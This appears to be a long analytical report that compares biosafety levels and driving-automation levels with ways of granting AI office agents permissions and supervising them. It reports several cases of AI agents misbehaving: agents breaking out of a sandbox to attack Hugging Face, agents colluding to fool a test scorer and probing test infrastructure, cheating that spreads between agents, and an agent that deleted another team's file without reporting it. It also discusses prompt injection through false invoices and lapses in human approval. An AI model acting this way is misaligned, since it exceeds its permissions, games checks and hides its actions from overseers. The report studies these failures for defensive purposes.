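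Anthropic has since addressed a small part of the criticism. An April 2026 version lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, request outside review of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Outside review is otherwise required only in narrow circumstances.

Vague commitments were a problem before the rewrite, and at other companies too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept its word. Flexible rules will tend to make this harder unless someone independent examines the assessments.

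It seems sensible for a permission scheme to specify exact barriers wherever people already know how to build them, such as a spending cap for an AI agent that pays invoices today. The "overly rigid" objection applies instead to lists of controls for AI agents that do not exist yet. For those agents, a scheme can do little more than name the questions that someone must answer first.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

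*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, for data that developers might use to train AI models in biology. The level depends on what a model could learn from the data. Most biological data would be BDL-0 and unrestricted, while BDL-4 would cover data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity. The name refers to biosafety levels, but the paper states that there is "no other relationship" between the two systems, so BDL-3 data need not come from a BSL-3 laboratory.

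### An AI agent can look for gaps

Unlike viruses, AI agents sometimes do something close to searching their containment for holes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke out of an offline workspace and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The workspace was supposed to provide the kind of isolation that rung 1 depends on. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

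*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the evaluation group METR, contains 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond the task and used some form of deception. The list includes only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote up, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is.

Unlike a pathogen, an AI agent can also read and respond to its rules, which is partly an advantage. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Without a warning, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. With a prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. But the warnings made four of the models cheat more, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure.

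A defender of the analogy can fairly reply that a sealed cabinet works the same way whatever pathogen is inside it, just as a payment cap at the bank works whatever the office agent tries. The charity should treat the prompt as an extra precaution.

An agent's barriers have to be tested differently from a laboratory's. A laboratory mostly guards against accidents and worn-out equipment, so a routine inspection finds many of the faults. Someone at the charity should also try to defeat the barriers, for example by emailing the office agent a false invoice for $600 with a note that the director has waived the limit. If the payment goes through, the limit was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing enforced it.

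### An AI agent works outside its container

A laboratory can do nearly all its work with the pathogen sealed in because its product is knowledge. An office agent, however, is not much use if it never affects anything outside its workspace, so every permission level above the first deliberately gives up some containment.

A BSL-4 laboratory filters the air it releases and treats waste before releasing it. Some computer systems for sensitive data work similarly. Bloomfield and colleagues describe "trusted research environments", in which researchers bring their programs to the data and only results that pass a risk check can leave. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England. An AI agent that analyses the charity's donor records could work this way and release only totals.

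The reply works less well for the office agent's main job. A filter can separate air from virus because they are physically different, but a helpful email and a harmful one are both text and may differ only in who receives them. Someone or something has to judge each email, so containment alone cannot make outgoing email safe.

The difference also affects what a trial can prove. Suppose the charity tries the office agent on rung 1 with a made-up inbox, and it files every message correctly. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about real use can be only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. If the made-up inbox contained no hostile messages, the trial gives no evidence of how the agent would treat one. Success on rung 1 is therefore a reason to try rung 2, but only weak support for allowing rung 4.

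### The hazard changes with the model, the prompt and the tools

A laboratory can look up a known pathogen's risk group. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is probably the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. In one scenario, according to Faisal, an AI agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

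| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences may be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. It also chose the scenarios to measure cheating, so the 0.8% figure doesn't estimate the chance that the office agent will mishandle an ordinary invoice.

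These figures mean that the hazard of "an AI agent that pays invoices" depends on which model it uses. If the charity's software supplier replaced one model with another, the cheating rate could rise many times over, even though the job and the tools stayed the same. Knowing the developer doesn't help much either, since the cheating rates of Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

A model's hazard score also depends on what is tested. The ranking on prompt injection looks quite different from the one on cheating, with Google's newest models among the strongest. Prompt injection may be the more important test for an office agent that reads mail from strangers. Kouremetis found that the prompt changes the hazard too.

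This objection weakens the analogy less than it first appears to, because modern biosafety considers the procedure as well as the species, as in the coronavirus tests. Under NIH's draft policy, assessors of a modified organism start from its parent. For a new version of its model, the charity could similarly start from the old assessment and repeat the tests. Until those tests were done, it would assume that every known weakness remained. A model with no test record would begin on rung 1.

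However, a parent model is a less reliable guide to its successor's behavior than a parent microbe is to a modified strain's. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and an update could as easily increase cheating by a similar amount. A laboratory also knows when it has modified an organism, whereas a supplier can update a model without the charity noticing. The charity's assessment should therefore specify the exact model version, the prompt and the tools, and it should lapse when any of them changes. The charity can only rely on this rule if the supplier agrees to announce updates.

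### Harm can leave through permitted channels

Most laboratory barriers stop a pathogen from leaving by a route that nobody intended, such as a torn glove or a leaking door. The office agent can do serious harm without breaking through any barrier, for example by forwarding a donor's bank details with the email tool the charity gave it. Even the read-only access at rung 2 can leak data, because an AI agent opens a web page by sending out the page's address, which can contain text copied from a private file.

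Bad behaviour can also spread between AI agents through records they are supposed to share. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

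The spread of a cheat between AI agents through a shared record resembles infection. A biosafety laboratory would remove contaminated material instead of labelling it and leaving it on the bench. Most AI agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected, so an organisation that runs several agents should likewise delete a bad example from the shared record and keep a copy where only people can read it.

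Permitted channels can fail in laboratories too. A CDC laboratory shipped the contaminated flu sample in 2014 by an ordinary, authorised route. Biosafety practice is to control what enters the channel by keeping records, treating waste and checking anything before it leaves. The charity can restrict email to known addresses, limit the number of messages per hour and block attachments from the donor folder. None of these measures will catch a harmful sentence in a message to a permitted address.

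Computer security is a closer analogy for this problem than the laboratory. Pirch and colleagues compare an AI agent to an operating system, with the AI model as an untrusted user and the surrounding software controlling access to everything else. Operating systems have long had to run programs that may be hostile but need to communicate. One of their basic techniques is to separate programs so that a compromised one cannot read or direct the others. All four AI agents in the study lacked this separation and fed trusted and untrusted text to the model together.

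The charity could apply the technique by splitting the office agent in two. One part would read the inbox and fill in a short form with fixed fields, such as the supplier, the amount and the invoice number. The other part would see only the form and handle payments and replies. A stranger could still get a false amount into the form by email, but could no longer give instructions to the software that holds the payment tool. The drawback is that a donor with an unusual question would have to wait for a member of staff.

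## How a driving feature is given an automation level

SAE International's driving-automation standard, J3016, bases a feature's level on who steers, who watches the road and who takes over when something goes wrong.

### Five questions

The standard relies on three terms. The operational design domain (ODD) is the conditions in which the maker intends a feature to work, such as motorways in dry weather below 60 km/h. Fallback is the response when the feature fails or leaves that domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the feature brings the car to a safe stop. A minimal risk condition is the stable state of the car after such a stop, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights flashing. The term is unrelated to "minimal risk" in research ethics.

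SAE International derives the level from five questions:

1. Does the feature steer or control speed continuously? A feature that does neither is Level 0. Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it acts only for a moment. Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a speed without responding to traffic.
2. Does it do both at once? A feature that does only one is Level 1. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, is an example.
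3. Does it also watch the road and respond to whatever happens there? If the driver has to complete this part, the feature is Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback every time? If it depends on a person even occasionally, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only within a limited ODD? If so, it is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

A Level 5 feature has to manage any road that a typically skilled person could drive, so it can still qualify if it cannot drive in a blizzard that would stop everyone. It can also qualify if the law bars it from crossing a border.

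Remote help can change the answer to question 4. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about the current edition, lists the new terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" among the more important changes. A remote assistant might look through a stopped car's cameras and tell it that the object in its lane is an empty bag. The feature still does all the driving, so it can be Level 4. If the feature sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback, it is Level 3.

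### One traffic-jam feature at three levels

Suppose a carmaker sells a feature for slow, dense traffic on motorways. It steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, so the answers to the first two questions are yes. Its level then depends on what the maker expects of the driver.

| Version | Who watches the road | Who performs the fallback | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Driver | Driver | 2 |
| B | Feature | Driver, at the feature's request | 3 |
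| C | Feature | Feature | 4 |

All three versions could feel the same from the driver's seat for an hour. In version A, a driver who reads email is neglecting the job. The driver can read email in version B and sleep in version C, but version B still requires the driver to respond when prompted. For example, if the car reaches a crash scene it cannot pass, the feature alerts the driver and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the driver takes over.

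The driver in version B has to be reachable but does not have to keep watch. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people notice without monitoring it. The driver should also notice a burst tyre, because the car will pull to one side, but need not notice that a wing mirror has lost its glass.

Some versions of B could pull over by themselves when the hard shoulder is clear. They would still be Level 3, because they would need the driver on a road without a shoulder. Others might stop in their lane if the driver never responds. The standard treats this as a separate emergency function of the vehicle, which does not raise the level either.

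### What the number leaves out

One car can offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, the Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and the level changes as the driver switches between them. People often use shorthand such as "a Level 3 car" anyway, which does little harm when the vehicle always drives itself. Božović (2026), for example, applies the shorthand to Waymo's driverless taxis in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*.

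The level is also incomplete without the ODD. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, and they are much easier to build than a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather. The standard therefore describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers label the levels without ranking them. It also states that failing to meet the definition of Level 4 does not make a feature unsafe. A Level 2 feature with an attentive driver could well be safer than a poor Level 4 feature.

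The maker of a driving feature assigns its automation level from the design intent because, according to SAE International, no complete set of tests could establish or verify the level. A test might show that a feature drove 1,000 km without help, but not whether the maker expects somebody to be ready to take over on the next kilometre. Poor performance and misuse do not change the level, so a driver who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature still has the duty to take over.

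These rules are clear in the text, but hardly anyone follows them. For *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (2026), Kim, Novakazi and colleagues held a workshop with experts from research, government and industry and examined advertising and owners' manuals. They found that people use the levels as a ranking in which higher is better. Some makers advertise "L2+" systems, although the standard rules out fractional and qualified levels. The manuals the researchers checked for six Level 2 systems gave brand names instead of levels. The paper also cites a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no car with a Level 3 system had yet reached the European market.

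Specialists also make mistakes when assigning levels. Kim and colleagues place lane keeping assistance at Level 1, but the standard excludes it because it intervenes only briefly. The feature they describe keeps the car centred in its lane, which would be Level 1, so the disagreement is probably about the name.

Kim and colleagues mainly object that one number combines what a system can do with what a person must do. The standard's text partly supports this, since it describes merging the division of roles and the driving conditions into one scale for simplicity. Kim and colleagues would describe capability and ODD separately from the person's duties, and give the public a few named modes such as "assisted driving" and "unsupervised automation". The workshop had only seven participants, all from Europe, and the researchers acknowledge that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise. Still,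 it is probably more useful for drivers to know that they must watch the road than that a feature is Level 2.

The 2021 edition is still the latest. SAE International and ISO began work on a successor in August 2023, but it is only a committee draft.

### How quickly people take over

Levels 2 and 3 both depend on a person taking over in time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average time from a request or a hazard to the driver's first intervention was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers about 75 metres. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

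Part of that range comes from how much time the drivers had. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Across studies that compared long and short deadlines, drivers with the longer one took 1.35 seconds more on average. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29. Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over. This is a problem for real Level 3 features because drivers would get little practice with a good one, which might need them only a few times a year.

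Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the same analysis, that some drivers could have taken much longer than their group's average, and that collisions come from such outliers. They also note that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well, so a driver who took the wheel in one second and then swerved into the next lane would have scored well.

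Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated an average delay of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers. The people in the manufacturers' test cars were presumably there to watch the road, while many simulator participants were reading or using a phone, so this average does not prove that simulators exaggerate the delay.

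Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed deadline for taking back control suits every driver. A short deadline endangers slow drivers, while a very long one adds little safety and may lead drivers to treat an early request as a false alarm. The researchers suggest that the car should predict how long the driver will need in each situation and add a margin. The idea is reasonable but depends on accurate predictions, and the researchers say it needs more study.

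Takeovers at Level 2 are different because the car often gives no warning. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and analyses 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following traffic. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off.

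They then looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The takeover did not necessarily increase the danger, because a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect, and nobody knows what the system would have done if it had stayed on. But the results show that a car does not become safe the moment a person takes control. Many of the recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, an add-on driving system, and who may be keener and more practised than ordinary drivers.

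### Whether people watch

A supervising driver first has to notice the problem. Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT (2021) studied 290 times that drivers switched off Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards, and looked more at things unrelated to driving.

Drivers may also become less attentive as they get used to a feature. Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. Some had a Volvo with a feature that steered and controlled speed, and after a month of using it they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. The group was very small, and some drivers may sensibly have looked away when the road was empty. Neither study shows how many crashes such lapses cause.

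Standards bodies have begun to address driver inattention. Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* includes an ISO specification, published in October 2025, on driver readiness at Level 2. J3016 itself assigns the driver a role, which the driver keeps even while ignoring the road, but it sets no requirements for checking on the driver.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows what can happen when nobody supervises an automated car. An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator paid to supervise from behind the wheel had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the collision.

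Those 5.6 seconds are about twice the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. But for most of that time the software did not ask the operator to take over, because she was expected to notice the danger herself. The Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators, and doing too little about the complacency that automation tends to produce. Uber had earlier removed a second operator from its test cars. The crash shows that a person paid to supervise can still fail to do so, though one case can't show how often that happens.

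### The dispute over declared levels

The operator in Tempe had much the same duties as a driver using a Level 2 feature, but J3016 classifies a test car's feature by the level its developer intends for the finished product. A feature intended to be Level 4 is therefore Level 4 from its first road test, even while a test driver supervises it. This rule stops a developer from avoiding the higher label by putting a person in the seat.

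In October 2020, Tesla began releasing a city-streets feature, part of its "Full Self-Driving" package, to selected customers. California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles apply only from Level 3 up. They require a permit, trained test drivers, collision reports and a yearly report of disengagements, which are the times a test driver took over or the system switched itself off. Tesla told the state that its feature was Level 2, so these rules did not apply to the customers' driving.

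Critics, including the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen, argued that Tesla was really testing a Level 4 feature. Its executives had promised for years that the cars would drive themselves, and the feature already attempted whole trips. In their view, customers were untrained test drivers, and the public did not receive the reports that a company declaring a higher level would have provided.

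Tesla answered that the driver must supervise at all times and remains responsible. It told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the feature could not recognise or respond to some events, such as those involving road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. It also said that the final release of the city-streets feature would stay at Level 2. Both statements fit the standard, which defines Level 2 by this kind of limited detection and lets the manufacturer assign the level.

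Both sides have good arguments, the critics from the purpose of the rule and Tesla from its wording. The standard cannot settle the dispute because the level depends on intent, which the standard provides no way to check. A regulator would have to infer intent from other evidence, such as development plans, investor presentations and instructions to drivers. In January 2022 the California department told Tesla that it was reconsidering its position, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations.

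A 2021 federal order partly closed the gap by requiring makers to also report the more serious crashes involving Level 2 systems. California does not require disengagement reports for Level 2. A maker's choice of label therefore still determines how much the public learns about a feature. This gives the maker a reason to choose the lower level, and it can still advertise the feature as "L2+".

The same technology can also appear under two labels. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin run a version of its Full Self-Driving software, and Tesla reports their crashes in the federal category for Levels 3 to 5. This is consistent with J3016, since customers have no duty to supervise a robotaxi. Outsiders therefore cannot work out a level by watching how a car drives.

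### Rules for Levels 3 and 4 in late 2026

The standard is voluntary, so permission to use a feature comes from other rules. For Level 3, a United Nations regulation in force since 2021 sets requirements for automated lane keeping in the countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 2023. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must stop itself, which J3016 does not require of a Level 3 feature. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop. That is far longer than the average takeover time, but shorter than the slowest group averages in the meta-analysis.

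China defines the automation levels in one national standard and sets safety requirements in another. It issued a new standard for the levels in June 2026, according to Sina's *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (2026). This standard is voluntary, and eleven carmakers and suppliers helped draft it. The safety standard for autonomous driving systems that followed in August is mandatory, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The government had already approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for particular roads and limited speeds.

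Level 4 rules vary more. The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 and plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. In the United States, states have largely decided where driverless cars may operate, and California grants permission in stages.

Carmakers do not have to offer the higher levels, even where the law permits them. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 traffic-jam feature in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada. But Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that the system the company is introducing in selected California cities in December 2026 is a driver-assistance system for whole trips. It can handle far more kinds of road than a traffic-jam feature, but the driver has to keep watching.

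## Deciding who supervises an AI agent by the driving method

The driving-automation standard, J3016, suggests four questions to ask about an AI agent: who notices trouble, who takes over, which domain the agent may work in, and what counts as a safe stop. Its questions about steering and speed have no counterpart in office work.

### Answers for the office agent

A driving level applies to a feature in use, so the charity should answer the questions separately for each of the office agent's tasks.

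| Task | Domain | Who notices trouble | Who takes over | Safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | The shared inbox and drive | The colleague who asked | The same colleague | Stop reading |
| Editing files | Named folders | Colleagues who use the files | The office manager, who can restore old versions | Finish saving the open file, then stop |
| Paying invoices | Known suppliers, up to $500 each, with a daily cap | The bank, if a payment breaks the limits; the bookkeeper, who reads the payment list every afternoon | The bookkeeper | Settle the current payment, start no others, list what went out |
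| Emailing outsiders | Replies to messages in the inbox | The person who releases each draft | The same person | Leave the draft unsent |

Payments under this plan resemble Level 3 driving. The agent works unwatched within its domain, and the bookkeeper has to be reachable when something falls outside that domain. If the bookkeeper goes on holiday without a deputy, the task has no fallback and the charity should stop the agent from making payments.

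An agent that drafts email for a person to approve does not match any driving level. A Level 2 driver can only correct a car that is already moving, while a person who approves each draft before it is sent can prevent a mistake. Offices can use prior approval because most of their work can wait, but how well it works depends on how carefully the person reads the drafts.

### Grading by the user's role

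Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use "autonomy" for how far an AI agent's design lets it work without involving its user. Their scale has five roles for the user:

1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and work, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for feedback. The user can pause it or request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
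4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential.
5. **Observer.** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues vary the user's role while keeping the model, the tools and the request the same. The user asks for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan and analyses the data personally, while as an approver, the user supplies a password and confirms the report's format. In J3016, the level likewise depends on what the designer intends.

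Unlike J3016, the scale leaves out the domain in which a system operates. A Level 5 driving feature has no limit on where it works, but an observer's agent could be confined to a sealed test environment, one of the few cases where Feng and colleagues think the role may be justified. The observer's duties are also less clear than a driver's. If the charity relied on the off-switch to prevent harm, somebody would have to watch the agent constantly, as at Level 2, so the role defined as involving the user least could demand the most attention.

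Their proposed test for the grade has a related problem. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then increases user involvement until it succeeds. An agent could fail the first round because it lacks the skill or because its designers made it wait for approval, so the test can't distinguish these two causes, which the scale is meant to separate.

The roles may also be hard to use. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) put them in a draft survey for software developers. The three people who tried the draft found the options slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. This was a small test, but the charity's staff could well have the same trouble.

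### Autonomy beside other properties

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, stay closer to the driving scale, adapting it into six grades of autonomy, A.0 to A.5. At A.2 a person must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3 the system does most tasks independently but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and giving that input is a different duty from taking over after a failure.

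They also grade efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. A Waymo driverless taxi scores 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older language model that they assess with access to tools, scores 3 for both. The taxi needs less supervision but can do fewer kinds of work, and a single score would not show both differences.

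The efficacy grade fits office software less well. It depends on whether the surroundings are simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the system affects the world only through people. A bank transfer by the office agent fits none of these categories, because it moves real money without involving a physical object or a person in between.

An outsider can check some of these properties by reading the agent's code. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a free toolkit for AI agents. Seven received the most autonomous score for how they involve people, meaning they never consult the user. The three raters agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was only 0.30 for the actions an agent can take, partly because developers can add their own tools. Reading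 the code is still better than relying on the maker's declared intent, as J3016 does, but it cannot show whether the person who receives a question thinks about the answer.

### Capability and permission at ExxonMobil

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil grades what an AI agent can do (C1 to C5) separately from what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5).

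| Allowed autonomy | Nickname | What the AI agent may do | Capability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Perform a single task when a person calls it | C1 or higher |
| A2 | Instructions on | Give advice, while people take all the actions | C2 or higher |
| A3 | Eyes on | Carry out work in several steps under supervision | C3 or higher |
| A4 | Mind on | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step | C4 or higher |
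| A5 | Mind off | Run operations under policies that people set beforehand | C5 |

At A3, a person supervises, and each action must be approved, be reversible, or come with some way to limit the damage. That is closer to Level 2 driving than to Level 3, at which the driver may look away. Because the numbers match, an employee who knows the driving levels could read "A3" as permission to stop watching.

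The decision has four steps:

1. Reviewers grade the agent's capability, which sets the highest autonomy they may consider.
2. They ask whether the risk is acceptable, using the company's existing questionnaires. They consider the possible harm, whether people could reverse it, and who would be accountable.
3. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower grade of autonomy.
4. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company does not deploy the agent without a redesign.

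ExxonMobil's data-engineering agent repairs gaps in a data platform that includes live readings from drilling sensors. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a coordinating component calls several specialised AI agents. One finds the gap, another reads the logs to diagnose the cause, and a third starts a repair job. Each specialised agent has capability level C3, but together they can plan and complete work towards a goal, so the reviewers graded the whole system C4.

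That grade would have permitted A4. The company chose A3 because an unsupervised backfill, a job that fills in missing past data, could corrupt other systems that use the data or waste a lot of computing power. A person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. Zheng and colleagues consider A3 safe enough because people can check the output against independent records, each specialised agent takes only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible. Their warning that a backfill can introduce errors silently weakens the last reason, because people cannot reverse an error they have not noticed.

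A second system advises engineers on oil and gas wells. The company graded it C3 but keeps it at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in the well. The two cases show reviewers using the framework but don't test whether it prevents accidents.

Using capability as a ceiling oddly restricts simple software. A program that sends the charity's fixed receipt needs almost no intelligence, so it would probably be C1 and could act only when a person called it. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may deserve more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table of ceilings doesn't allow for this.

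Capability in this sense also differs from an affordance. A C4 agent without a bank login cannot pay anyone, while a much weaker agent with the login might pay $5,000 by mistake. The charity has to check the agent's access as well as its skill.

### How people use approval prompts

Feng's approver and ExxonMobil's "eyes on" supervisor both have to consider the agent's requests. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. However, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Some of those rejections are presumably matters of taste, but people do say no when they have something substantial to judge.

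Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often. According to jc-aiwiki, the share of sessions in which users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, and interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns.

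This could be a sensible move from approving every step to watching for trouble. But people who use a product 750 times probably trust it more than those who stopped using it. Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences.

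Surveys suggest that developers do not check an agent more closely when they give it more freedom. Wu and colleagues questioned 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to examine requests less. Those who knew of security or privacy problems with AI agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of the others). This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and see more prompts, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for frequency and length of use. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of practitioners said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are in surveys like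 these.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 US residents from outside the software industry, a group more like the charity's staff. Each supervised a simulated day on which an AI agent proposed 18 actions involving email, travel and personal data. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of the actions that overreached.

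Fatigue can hardly explain that result, because they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language. They spent about eight seconds on each. Some of the extra actions looked helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of this group approved. But 35% approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 81% of them, which postponed those decisions until the agent was about to act. When the agent asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. Overall, they blocked about 40% of such actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on each action individually. The two designs differed in several ways, so the study doesn't establish why the group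 with rules did worse, and nobody had real money or messages at stake.

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those where a classifier checked actions instead. An AI model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the user approved a prompt that did not explain the command's effect on the files (a few reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain any command.

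Supervision can work, however. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an AI agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, mainly because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they missed some of the agent's actions because the screen changed too fast.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, attribute the failures to what engineers have called the "irony of automation" since 1983: the more a system does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it needs help. They argue that each approval requires the person to know the task, follow the agent's plan and remember its earlier actions. People may not notice when they stop doing this. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study of everyday AI use in which users often didn't notice their own lapses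 in oversight, but the finding is tentative because the study had only 12 participants.

 

The charity should therefore send its approvers few requests and make each one informative. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the changes were less likely to wave through several of the riskiest kinds of action. A payment request could show the bookkeeper the supplier, the amount, the last payment to that supplier and any change in bank details.

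### A domain without clear edges

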